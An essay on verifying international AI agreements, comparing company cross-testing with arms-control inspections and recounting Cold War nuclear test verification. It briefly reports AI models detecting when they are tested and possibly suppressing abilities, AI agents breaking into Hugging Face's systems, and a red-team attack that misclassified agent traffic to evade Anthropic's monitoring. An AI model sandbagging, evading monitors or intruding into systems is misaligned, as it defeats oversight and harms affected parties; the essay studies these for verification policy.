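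Researchers would not need many chips to develop many new AI methods. Scher cites an analysis finding that around half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than the equivalent of eight H100 chips to develop. That is under a thousandth of what fits into the smallest data centre that satellites reliably detect. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at large scale, so researchers who wanted to be sure a method would work there would need far more chips and would be easier to notice.

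Scher lists 28 verification mechanisms and sorts them by target. He puts whistleblowers and intelligence first among those aimed at covert projects. He cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model for paying informants. It gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. The list also includes international search warrants. A precedent for these is the chemical weapons treaty's challenge inspections, which no state has yet requested.

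Inspectors could do more at publicly known companies. They could place auditors inside the company full-time, as the US nuclear regulator has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Software could screen all of the company's code and pass on only the suspicious parts. The company might have to register its research plans in advance, or have employees from several divisions attest that no forbidden work is under way. Scher considers such attestations cheap but useless against a competent adversary.

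Scher also suggests that inspectors could catch secret research when somebody tries to use it. A covert team with a few chips would eventually want to train a large model with its new method, and most of the big clusters would be monitored. Inspectors could review the training code on those clusters for methods that nobody had published or declared. This fails if the team also has a large secret data centre, which he considers the hardest problem.

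Inspectors could use model tests only to look for unexpected improvement. If an agreement froze both computing and research, models should stop improving, so a sudden large improvement would suggest that somebody broke the rules. Regular joint tests with an unchanged protocol would provide the baseline. But Scher warns that researchers cannot predict well how much a given input should improve a model, and that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. He concludes that a jump in scores could show only that inspectors should investigate.

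People are the main source of evidence under a research restriction, but that may change. Scher expects AI systems to do a growing share of AI research, perhaps all of it by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need only computing power and would employ fewer people who might reveal it.

### What a cross-test practises

If two companies test each other's models through an API with some safeguards off, their work fully covers one of the inspectors' tasks in this table and partly covers several others.

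| Inspectors' task | Rule it serves | In a cross-test |
|---|---|---|
| Test a declared model for the forbidden ability | Deployment ban | Practised |
| Reconcile two teams' conflicting scores | Deployment ban | Practised between companies, so only partly practised for states |
| Protect the host's weights and the visitors' questions | Deployment ban | Partly practised: the weights stay with the host, but the questions pass through its servers |
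| Show that the tested model is the one in use | Deployment ban | Partly practised: the teams agree on a version, but the visitors take the host's word for it |
| Compare a model's abilities over time | Research restriction | Partly practised, if the companies repeat the same tests |
| Count chips and account for their hours | Training limit | Not practised |
| Re-run part of a declared training run | Training limit | Not practised |
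| Review code, research plans and experiment logs | Research restriction | Not practised |
| Interview staff and protect whistleblowers | All three | Not practised |
| Find models, runs and sites that nobody declared | All three | Not practised |

Deeper access would change some of these entries. If each company let the other's staff work inside its offices and read internal records, those staff would get some practice in reviewing code and asking awkward questions, but none in searching for a data centre that the host had left off its list.

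### A worked example

A hypothetical treaty bans models with a certain dangerous ability and limits training runs. One party declares a single frontier model and 20 data centres. The inspectors have the model attempt the dangerous task 100 times, and it fails every time.

If the model's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails 100 times in a row is (1 − *p*)^100, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3%. At any higher rate, the inspectors would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, so they can report with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3%. After 300 failures in a row, the limit is about 1%. Dividing three by the number of runs gives a close approximation of this limit.

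Somebody who can try 100 times, with a 3% chance of success each time, has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Negotiators would therefore have to agree on how many attempts a terrorist could make before they could say how many test runs are enough. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, that the inspectors are as good at eliciting the ability as the terrorist would be, and that neither the model nor its developer is suppressing it.

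Suppose two of the 20 data centres are breaking the training limit, and the inspectors visit five at random. The chance that they miss the first violator is 15/20. If they miss it, 14 of the other 19 sites are also unvisited, so the chance that they miss the second is 14/19. Multiplying the two gives about 55%, which leaves a 45% chance of visiting at least one violator. If the inspectors recognise a breach at only 70% of the violating sites they visit, the chance of catching at least one violator falls to about 32%.

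Repeated inspections raise the chance of catching a violator. If inspectors visit a new random sample of five of the 20 sites each quarter, the violators carry on all year, and every visit to a violator exposes it, the chance of catching at least one during the year is about 91%. Inspectors would have to visit 16 of the 20 sites to reach 95% in a single round.

If the party does its forbidden training at a twenty-first site that it never declared, inspectors who choose only from the declared list will never visit it, even if they visit every site on the list. They need some other lead, such as a satellite image, a missing batch of chips or an informant.

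Baker and colleagues reason that a rational cheat picks the kind of violation that inspectors are least likely to catch, so the chance of catching the cheat is roughly the lowest of the separate chances. Suppose inspectors have a 95% chance of exposing a forbidden ability in the declared model, a 91% chance of catching a violation at a declared site and a 20% chance of finding a hidden site. The cheat hides a site, and the regime has a 20% chance of catching the violation. This matters for rehearsal because better model testing would raise that figure only once the other checks were as reliable, or under a rule so narrow that hidden sites didn't matter.

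### How quickly inspectors would have to find a breach

Inspectors also have to find a breach while the other side can still respond to it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development while their stocks of chips keep growing. One country starts six months behind. If it secretly resumes work on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it waits a year to cheat, it needs 8.61 months, and after two years only 5.74, because it has more chips to cheat with. An inspection system that takes ten months to uncover a secret programme would therefore detect cheating that began on the first day before the country caught up, but would be too late if the cheating began a year into the pause.

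Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter cheating. In his example, complying is worth 2.5 to a country, cheating without a response from the other side is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. If inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability *q*, cheating is worth 1.0 × *q* + 3.2 × (1 − *q*) on average, which falls to 2.5 when *q* is about 32%. Deterrence can therefore work even when inspectors would miss most violations, although at that detection rate a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of not being caught in time.

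As the time for a response shrinks, inspectors must work faster to keep the same 32% chance, and monitoring costs more. In the example, the cost exceeds what the two countries gain from the agreement after 18.9 months. Halving the cost extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and has no evidence of how much countries value control of AI, so these durations are not forecasts.

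In the model, an agreement lasts 14.8 months instead of 18.9 if a country needs one month to respond after a finding. A month spent arguing over whether the finding is real would presumably shorten it by about as much. Teams that had agreed during joint testing on how to settle disputed results might avoid that delay, at least when the dispute is about a test of an AI model.

### Physical measurement and the range of inspection powers

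Nuclear inspectors can usually measure what a treaty limits. States without nuclear weapons declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it on site and keep facilities under surveillance (*Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, 2023). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, by Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz, describes a case from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two missiles carried different arrangements of warheads, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons they gave off.

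No instrument can measure how dangerous an AI model is, and copying a model leaves no trace comparable to a missing kilogram of plutonium. Chips are more like nuclear material because they take up space, use power and come from a few factories, and inspectors can count them. Experience with nuclear inspections is therefore most applicable to a limit on training compute, but cross-testing gives almost no practice in verifying one. Cross-testing gives the most practice for a deployment ban, where inspectors would have no physical quantity to measure and would depend most on methods that both sides had already tried.

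Nuclear inspectors have needed outside help to find what states hid, even with good instruments. Wasil and colleagues recount that an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, after which the IAEA inspected and found violations. Defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons, which nobody had the power to look for under the Biological Weapons Convention.

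Arms control agreements differ widely in what they let inspectors do. *Trust but Quantify*, an Uppsala University project by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored 31 of them from 0 to 100 on six criteria: how many verification mechanisms the agreement has, how much access inspectors get, whether inspectors are independent of the parties, whether inspections happen automatically, its provisions on satellites and other national means of verification, and how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover. The first two criteria had the most weight.

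| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (American and Soviet strategic nuclear arms) | 58.69 |
| New START (its successor, which expired in February 2026) | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty (intermediate-range missiles) | 53.74 |
| JCPOA (the 2015 Iran nuclear deal) | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty (no nuclear weapons on the ocean floor) | 13.82 |

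The team did this work at a two-day research sprint and chose the weights itself, so small differences in score mean little. The scores measure the powers a treaty grants, not how many violations inspectors caught. But the gap between the top and bottom scores is too wide for the choice of weights to explain. START I, which scored highest, let each side keep inspectors at certain facilities around the clock to check every vehicle big enough to carry a missile covered by the treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention, with less than a third of START I's score, has no formal inspection process.

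The danger of the weapon explains only part of this range. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, yet biological weapons scored near the bottom. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to politics, because the United States and the Soviet Union had the same reason to demand strict checks and the same ability to carry them out. An American–Chinese agreement on AI might come close to that symmetry. The team still expects AI agreements to rely on reporting duties and on checks triggered by particular events, because deep access to models and training data would be much harder to justify. Under such an agreement, inspectors might seldom get as much access to a foreign model as engineers do in a cross-test.

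## The objection that companies testing each other is unlike states inspecting each other

Sceptics doubt that companies testing each other's AI systems is good practice for verifying treaties. The engineers in a cross-test see a lot because the host company has invited them in, but the host can withdraw the invitation, and the engineers cannot demand more access than it offers. Both companies usually want to find flaws so that the host can fix them, whereas an inspector looks for a breach that the inspected state may be hiding. Companies also guard trade secrets rather than military ones, and their testers may never work on a treaty. If these differences are large enough, companies could test each other for years without teaching states much about inspection.

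### Consent

A company can withdraw from a joint test at any time, even before it begins. In September 2026, Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* described a proposed contract under which each company would get API access to the other's commercial models and promise not to keep the data. Citing a second-hand summary, Ehsan (2026) claimed in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies had abandoned the deal at the contract stage for unknown reasons. If that is right, they faced no visible consequences for withdrawing.

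States can leave treaties too, so the difference is one of degree. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found that they mostly set out how a state may withdraw. Some require the state to name the extraordinary events that led it to leave. For a limit on training compute, Finke recommends four months' notice, because that is the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. About seven in ten of the 86 agreements in an earlier study required at least that much notice. Finke also assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, since little else would bind them. The law can also be unclear. For example, the United Nations still does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

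A state leaving a treaty has to announce it and then wait, which gives the others time to respond. By contrast, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) mentions exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before outside evaluators publish their findings. A company with such a clause could leave as soon as the evaluators found something. Two companies that wanted better practice for a treaty could promise each other a notice period and a public statement if either quit.

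### Authority

Visiting testers can see only what their contract allows. In July and August 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They had nobody to appeal to, whereas a state has no right to refuse a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty.

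State inspectors' powers are also limited and have to be negotiated. Nuclear inspectors may visit only agreed points within declared facilities, and the host state may send its own people with them. Testers who negotiate access with a company learn which restrictions ruin a test and which are only inconvenient, and treaty drafters need to know this. The two kinds of inspection still differ when access is refused. The IAEA's board can take a refusal to the UN Security Council, while testers visiting a company can only mention it in their report, and only if their contract lets them publish one.

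### Incentive

Testing methods that work when a company cooperates may fail against a state that lies. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Changing a single setting made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, which made that traffic much less likely to be monitored. Anthropic had good reason to want to learn of this weakness, whereas a state that had broken a treaty would want to hide the violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* plans for such a state rather than for a company evading domestic rules.

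Companies also have things to hide. Ehsan quotes Elon Musk's warning that a company would face enormous liability if it released a model after a rival had warned about it. Charnock and colleagues note that a federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A company that fears being sued may keep testers away from the most damaging evidence, so the testers do get some practice with reluctant hosts.

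The reward for deceiving a tester would be much larger under a treaty than in an ordinary cross-test, which doesn't raise anyone's compute limit. If an agreement raised the limit once models met some safety condition, Finke expects developers to put substantial effort into meeting the condition, regardless of its purpose.

Good behaviour in a test may also be a poor guide to later behaviour. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They note that a country's conduct under today's constraints may not predict what it will do once AI has made it far stronger, and that its leaders and their aims can change. A government that meant to cheat later could take part in undemanding exercises now and gain goodwill.

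The objection weakens the case for familiarity as a source of trust between governments. It weakens the case for procedures less, because an agreed number of test runs or a secure way to handle weights works the same whatever the host intends. Patell and Guest also think rivals are easier to reassure when they are unsure how dangerous the other side will be, since a modest increase in confidence may then be enough.

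### Secrecy and people

A company can sue for damages if a visiting tester leaks a trade secret, but a state that loses a military secret has no such remedy, and a confidentiality agreement signed by a foreign inspector would be hard to enforce. Even API access can help a rival, as Ehsan notes, because the rival can train a cheaper model on the answers it receives.

Companies and states have different secrets, but their methods of protecting them are more alike. Charnock and colleagues give several examples. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in lockable offices with read-only access to a bank's systems. In patent cases, lawyers read source code on the other side's secured computers. Visitors to certain American sites that hold classified intelligence hand over their phones, and those without clearance are escorted. Staff who had learned to run such arrangements for a rival company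 could run them for a foreign inspector.

In AI, the line between commercial and military secrets is also blurred. The US government has awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for military uses of AI. Patell and Guest cite research showing that when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. An American–Chinese cross-test would therefore raise questions of national security from the start. It would be more realistic practice than a test between two American companies, but harder to get permission for.

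Even testers who want to become inspectors may not be allowed to. States can reject individual IAEA inspectors, partly to protect industrial secrets, and might also reject former company testers. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods before evaluators join a developer's competitors, and the US bars some senior bank examiners for a year from working for banks they have examined. After a year's wait, much of a tester's technical knowledge would be out of date.

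The better reply is that cross-tests prepare companies to host inspectors. If a treaty covered commercial models, the lawyers, engineers and security staff who had hosted a rival's testers would also host the treaty's inspectors. Their experience would be useful even if no tester ever became an inspector. It would not help if a government developed its most dangerous models itself.

### When proof of compliance helps a rival

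The need for secrecy can prevent an agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the access needed to prove compliance often reveals things that would help the other side in a war or an arms race. In their model, one state may arm in secret while another tries to find out. A deal needs enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the monitoring state learns enough to do better by attacking or racing ahead than by keeping the deal (the security requirement).

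An example with invented numbers shows where the minimum comes from. Suppose a secret attempt to arm uses resources worth 1 and succeeds 10% of the time, and success is worth 50 more to the cheat than being punished. Cheating then brings an expected gain of 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. Suppose also that the deal is worth 10 more to the two states together than its collapse, and that the monitoring state offers all 10 as a reward for compliance. The cheat loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapons, or if it fails and the monitors notice it. If monitors notice an attempt with probability τ, the chance of losing the reward is 0.1 + 0.9τ. Without the model's discount for later gains, cheating stops being worthwhile when the expected loss, 10 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), reaches 4, which happens when τ is about 33%.

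The security requirement limits how much access the host can allow. If the host can safely allow only enough to give monitors a 25% chance of catching cheating, no deal is possible. If a better inspection method lets it safely allow a 40% chance, a deal becomes possible. Without the security problem, the model always permits a deal, however tempting cheating is, because the host can keep admitting inspectors until they are certain to catch it.

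Coe and Vaynman use the trade-off to explain why Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The United States was trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam, so inspecting it would have exposed both. High-level American officials took the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its forces partly because inspectors would have seen how weak they were. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could watch being built.

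AI has several features that make the trade-off severe. Coe and Vaynman expect monitoring to be more intrusive when the thing to be limited is small, quick to produce or hard to tell from civilian goods, and AI models are all three. The danger to the host grows when other secrets are kept in the same place, as they would be in a data centre with military customers. By their account, the 2015 Iran nuclear deal allowed thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of military bases, where inspectors might have gathered targeting information. An AI agreement could similarly open commercial data centres and leave military ones closed.

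The INF Treaty of 1987 offers some hope that limited access can ease the trade-off. Early in the 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either. They then proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that would detect banned missiles without revealing details of permitted ones. Soviet political leaders concluded that their military's objections were more about hiding waste and incompetence than protecting the country.

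Coe and Vaynman credit these new procedures and the Soviet change of mind, rather than joint practice, so the case supports the rehearsal claim only indirectly. Practice could also contribute to both kinds of change. Engineers can discover which checks still work when they see less, and hosts can find out what visitors learn. Practice won't help where the host's fear is justified. More visits to Saddam's palaces would have confirmed that inspections endangered him. At most, practice might have taught the Americans that a host who refuses access isn't necessarily hiding a weapon.

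### False confidence

Friendly tests could also persuade governments to trust methods that fail against a determined cheat. *Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits of AI companies into four levels by how much confidence they justify. The lowest level is a few weeks of work through an API with a little internal information, which is roughly what a cross-test offers. Auditors at this level largely take the company's word and cannot detect intentional concealment. Auditors at the third level get the model weights and years of monitoring. Even then, a party that expected the company to cheat at every opportunity would not rely on the results when the stakes were very high.

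Only the highest level, which the paper compares to a treaty, would work against such a company. This level includes unannounced inspections, several teams with no shared dependencies, rewards for whistleblowers, and deliberate attacks on the verification methods themselves. In January 2026, the paper described it as not yet feasible, but possibly ready in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

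Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival is hiding a forbidden model. The rival then passes a test that found 90% of the problems in friendly exercises and never raised a false alarm. If the test is equally good at finding deliberate concealment, the government should lower its estimate to about 2%. If the test finds only 5% of deliberate concealment, the estimate should fall only to about 19%. A government that wrongly relied on the 90% figure would greatly underestimate the risk.

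States don't need perfect verification methods. American negotiators understood that the Soviet Union could hide some violations from the INF inspections, but still judged the inspections good enough. They could make that judgment because they had thought about what the inspections would miss. A joint test in which nobody tries to deceive the testers cannot measure how often deception would work. Testers can help by publishing the assumptions behind their results, although a minister may read only the conclusion.

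### An exercise in place of an agreement

Governments might also put off an agreement with Beijing on inspections if companies are already checking each other. Ehsan warns that two dominant companies that certify each other could keep out smaller competitors without making AI much safer, and says regulators have accepted such arrangements before.

In a 2026 book on arms control, Vaynman argues that political change at home can push rival states into agreements. States that used to rely on informal understandings tend to hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while states that expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification. If company exercises made informal understandings look sufficient, Washington and Beijing might settle for light monitoring. Vaynman's argument is about governments, though, and cooperation between companies may not have the same effect.

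At least one company has called for rules while cooperating with rivals. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, OpenAI's policy chief said the company supported federal legislation on catastrophic AI risks while it was holding safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He saw no need for an antitrust waiver for the talks. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, reports that OpenAI also asked the United States to lead work on global technical standards. Such statements are easy to make, and a company may prefer rules it helped write.

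Companies have a more selfish reason to want rules for everyone. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer risks lawsuits and bad publicity by volunteering for outside scrutiny, and can avoid both by staying out. Participants would gain if their competitors had to accept the same scrutiny.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines how voluntary tests might grow into regulation. Companies would first have to share the results of their own tests. Government institutes and other third parties would later run tests themselves, and regulators might eventually use the results to decide whether a company could release a high-risk model. Governments would have to act at each step, so the process could stall at any of them. The plan is also for domestic regulation, and would not by itself let inspectors into another country. Companies could make a stall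 less likely by agreeing in advance on a date for handing their protocol to a government institute.

### Making an exercise more like an inspection

Four changes would bring a company exercise closer to an inspection. Each narrows some of the differences and leaves others.

| Change | Differences it narrows | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Government observers | People, because officials learn the work; secrecy, because hosts have to protect information from a state | The observers can't demand anything, and either company can leave |
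| A written dispute procedure | Authority, because a refusal has consequences; consent, if the procedure includes a notice period | The host still wants the test to succeed, and no state stands behind the penalty |
| A secretly planted breach | Incentive, because somebody is trying to deceive the testers | The deceivers have a small budget and lose little if the testers find them out |
| A trial visit to a data centre | Secrecy and people, because hosts and visitors practise a physical inspection | The host has agreed to the visit, and nobody searches for undeclared sites |

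Government observers would watch the tests and sit in when the two teams argued about a score. *Frontier AI Auditing* predicts that treaty-grade audits will need governments for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information. If the observers came from the rival state, the host would worry about spying, as Iraq did with its inspectors. A third country's testing institute could observe instead and report only whether both sides had followed the rules. Coe and Vaynman think a neutral monitor could in principle avoid the trade-off between transparency and security, if both states trust it to report cheating and to keep the other's spies out.

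A dispute procedure might begin with a written request for a record. A host that refused would have to give a specific reason, as Charnock and colleagues recommend, and a mediator would decide within a few days whether a redacted copy would do. If the host still refused, the testers would assume in their report that the record counted against it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends both mediation and such adverse inferences, for which it cites precedents in financial auditing. Treaty drafters would learn from a few real disputes which records cause trouble. A company could still break the contract, and the consequences might be no worse than an embarrassing report.

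Planting a breach takes more organisation. A small group at the host company would hide a forbidden ability in a model, or leave a training run out of the log, and give a sealed description to a referee. In some rounds the group would plant nothing, so that the referee could also count false accusations. If the testers found 12 of 20 planted breaches, their detection rate would be 60%, but with so few rounds the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. It would probably be lower against a state, which could spend years and far more money on the deception. Still, governments would have a detection rate measured against people trying to cheat, as they would from the testbed at Lucid Computing.

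The trial visit would fill the largest gap in the practice that cross-testing provides, since inspectors of a compute limit would spend much of their time in data centres. Chemical companies hosted similar trial inspections before the treaty banning chemical weapons. Visitors would arrive with the host's list of chips, count the chips on site and ask about any difference. The host would cover unrelated equipment. The contract could let the visitors choose the day. Charnock and colleagues include unannounced assessments among the options for AI developers.

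Such a visit could also give rough figures for the trade-off between detecting false declarations and protecting secrets. The host would remove some chips from the list beforehand, and the referee would record whether the visitors noticed. Afterwards, the visitors would write down everything they had learned about the site's security, customers and design. By repeating the visit with less access each time, the two sides could see at what point the visitors began to miss the discrepancy, and how much sensitive information they still learned. Visitors who were spying would not report what they had learned, so the host should try this first with its own security experts as visitors. The figures would apply only to commercial sites. At a military data centre the host would have more to lose, and a government might not let inspectors in.

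## Past joint exercises that fed into arms control treaties

The chemical companies' trial inspections are one of four joint exercises whose methods were later used in an arms control treaty or whose participants later worked on one. The other three concerned nuclear tests. These four exercises are the closest thing to direct evidence on whether lessons from an exercise carry over to a treaty. But an exercise may have contributed little to the treaty that followed it, since governments that have already decided to reach an agreement are also more likely to allow an exercise.

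### An environmental group's seismic stations

*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a complete ban on nuclear tests around 1960 but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. In 1963 they settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could check from a distance. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to Physics Today's *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, the treaty remained unratified although both countries had said since 1976 that they were complying. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit and gave poor verification as a reason not to negotiate a full ban.

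Part of the dispute was about how rock affects estimates of a test's yield. Seismologists estimate the yield of an underground test from the strength of its seismic waves. The rock beneath the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, weakens these waves less than the rock beneath the Nevada Test Site does, so a Soviet test looks bigger than an American one of the same yield. Suppose the Soviet waves arrive twice as strong. Magnitude is logarithmic, so doubling the strength adds 0.3. If magnitude rises by 0.8 for every tenfold increase in yield (a round figure for illustration), the extra 0.3 multiplies the estimated yield by 10^(0.3/0.8), or about 2.4, so a legal test of 100 kilotons would look like an illegal one of 240.

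In May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed in Moscow that American and Soviet scientists run seismic stations near each other's main nuclear test sites. According to his 1987 account, *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, the Soviet Academy of Sciences got its government's approval within six days and signed an agreement on 28 May. NRDC had no seismologists, so it raised about a million dollars in three weeks and recruited some from American universities. They set up the first station on 9 July with colleagues from Moscow's Institute of Physics of the Earth. By the end of August they had three, each about 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site.

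The Soviet government kept the Americans out of the test site. When it resumed nuclear testing in February 1987, it also insisted that the stations not record its tests. A military official flew to each station a few days before a test, and the team shut down and sealed the instruments until the day after. The scientists had trouble getting back to the stations, so the instruments were off about half the time over the next two months. Cochran thought the shutdowns were acceptable because the project's purpose was to show that such stations would detect an unannounced test. The shutdowns also gave NRDC formal advance notice of Soviet tests.

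The US government was more restrictive. It would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed Nevada sites only if they first watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of the measuring method it preferred. The Soviet side refused. With visas for only seven days, its seismologists had to choose the three Nevada sites from California, using slides, rock samples and geological maps. The full Nevada network did not start until early 1988, according to Amramina and Pilipenko's (2018) history of the project, *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний* ("The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests").

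The teams calibrated the two networks with chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tonnes. They found that three stations 200–300 kilometres from a test site could reliably detect explosions down to about 0.01 kilotons, one fifteen-thousandth of the treaty's limit. Soviet seismologists could locate an explosion to within 3–5 kilometres. The recordings also confirmed that the rock differed enough that, at equal distances, waves from an explosion in Kazakhstan would be more than twice as strong as waves from an equal explosion in Nevada.

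Cochran explained how the stations could help correct for this. A wave loses as much strength travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as it does in the other direction, and the US government knew the yields of its own tests. Seismologists could therefore use American tests recorded in Kazakhstan to measure how much the journey weakens a wave, then apply the same correction to Soviet tests recorded in Nevada.

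The project also trained people. Two minutes before one scheduled explosion, a recorder in Kazakhstan began to move, and many people there thought the charge had gone off early. An American seismologist named Eissler immediately recognized it as a distant earthquake. A year earlier, she had been finishing a dissertation on Hawaii's volcanoes. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Keeps Seismic Ear to Soviet Ground* reported that by 1987 no other Western scientist knew as much about running seismic stations in the Soviet Union.

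In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a new protocol to the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It allowed each side to monitor the other's tests, inspect the site of an explosion, and use three seismic stations from the testing country's national network. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) had also put three stations around each test site, but this is weak evidence that the negotiators copied NRDC. They could easily have chosen three independently, because it is the smallest number of stations that can locate an explosion using distances alone.

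The people involved provide a clearer link. Priestley, of the University of Nevada, and Rozhkov, of the Moscow institute, both worked on the private project and later published a joint analysis of the Soviet explosion in the governments' own 1988 experiment.

Amramina and Pilipenko, who both work at the Moscow institute that ran the Soviet side, credit the private project with getting the test ban talks moving again. Their interviews support a narrower claim. Seismologists who took part told them that specialists already knew most of the results, including the difference in the rock. The project's main effect was to show politicians and the public what seismology could do, which made it harder for officials to claim that nobody could verify a ban.

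The project followed Mikhail Gorbachev's decision to stop Soviet tests in July 1985 and his promise that verification would be no obstacle to a ban. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), a leading Soviet scientist said the government had approved the stations to convince sceptics. In Washington, the project went against official policy and had little immediate effect. The administration was still refusing to lift its visa restrictions in April 1987.

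### The Joint Verification Experiment

CORRTEX, the method Washington preferred, measures yield at the test site. Engineers bury a cable close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and electrical pulses track how much of the cable is left. A bigger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so the wave's speed gives the yield. According to *Test ban compliance*, an article in the journal Science, American officials wanted this method because distant seismic measurements were not accurate enough to check the yield limit. The physicist F. K. Lamb noted that on-site methods were more intrusive than seismic ones.

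Soviet experts replied that CORRTEX depends on an honest host. Cochran reported that if the visitors did not know exactly how the cable lay relative to the bomb, or what the rock was like, their estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or more. With an error of a factor of two, a reading of 120 kilotons could mean a true yield anywhere from 60 to 240 kilotons. The method also worked poorly below 75 kilotons. A seismic station hundreds of kilometres away needs much less information from the host about a particular test.

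The United States and the Soviet Union settled the argument with an experiment. Weapons scientists from both countries joined the diplomats in Geneva in 1987, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The foreign ministers signed an agreement on the experiment in Moscow in late May 1988. On 17 August the Americans exploded a bomb in Nevada while a Soviet team measured it with its own equipment, and in September the Soviets did the same with an American team at Semipalatinsk.

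The seismologists Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, estimated the yield of the Soviet explosion at 118 kilotons, using recordings from four stations up to about 750 kilometres away. They calculated this from a relation between wave strength and yield at the Nevada Test Site. Applying it to a Soviet site was less of a problem than it might seem, because the waves they used travel mainly through the earth's crust and the two sites differ mostly deeper down.

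The on-site measurements gave the seismologists an explosion of measured yield at each test site. Using these as reference points, American and Soviet specialists concluded that the Soviet Union had never exceeded 150 kilotons. The 1990 protocol provided for inspections at the test site and for seismic stations, and both countries ratified the treaty that year, 16 years after signing it.

The experiment's procedures already had a use, because the governments had ordered them for this treaty and scientists from the same laboratories went on to discuss verification in Geneva. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, nevertheless thought the main result was "the chance for interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists". Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific director of a Soviet weapons laboratory, recalled an American who said he could no longer imagine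 starting a war with people he had come to know.

These recollections come from an archive that celebrates American–Russian cooperation, and participants tend to remember such work fondly. But the recollections fit with what Mayhew and colleagues learned from former nuclear negotiators, who stressed personal relationships. The relationships outlasted the negotiations, and veterans of the Soviet laboratory wrote in 2018 that the experiment had opened the way to contacts among thousands of scientists. These ties could not keep the governments on good terms. Both countries' nuclear agencies sent delegations to Nevada for the 25th anniversary in 2013, but the 30th passed without official recognition, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*.

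Both governments had already decided they wanted a way to ratify the 1974 treaty, and they designed this experiment to remove an obstacle to ratification. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory at the time, later wrote that nobody would have believed such an experiment possible a year earlier.

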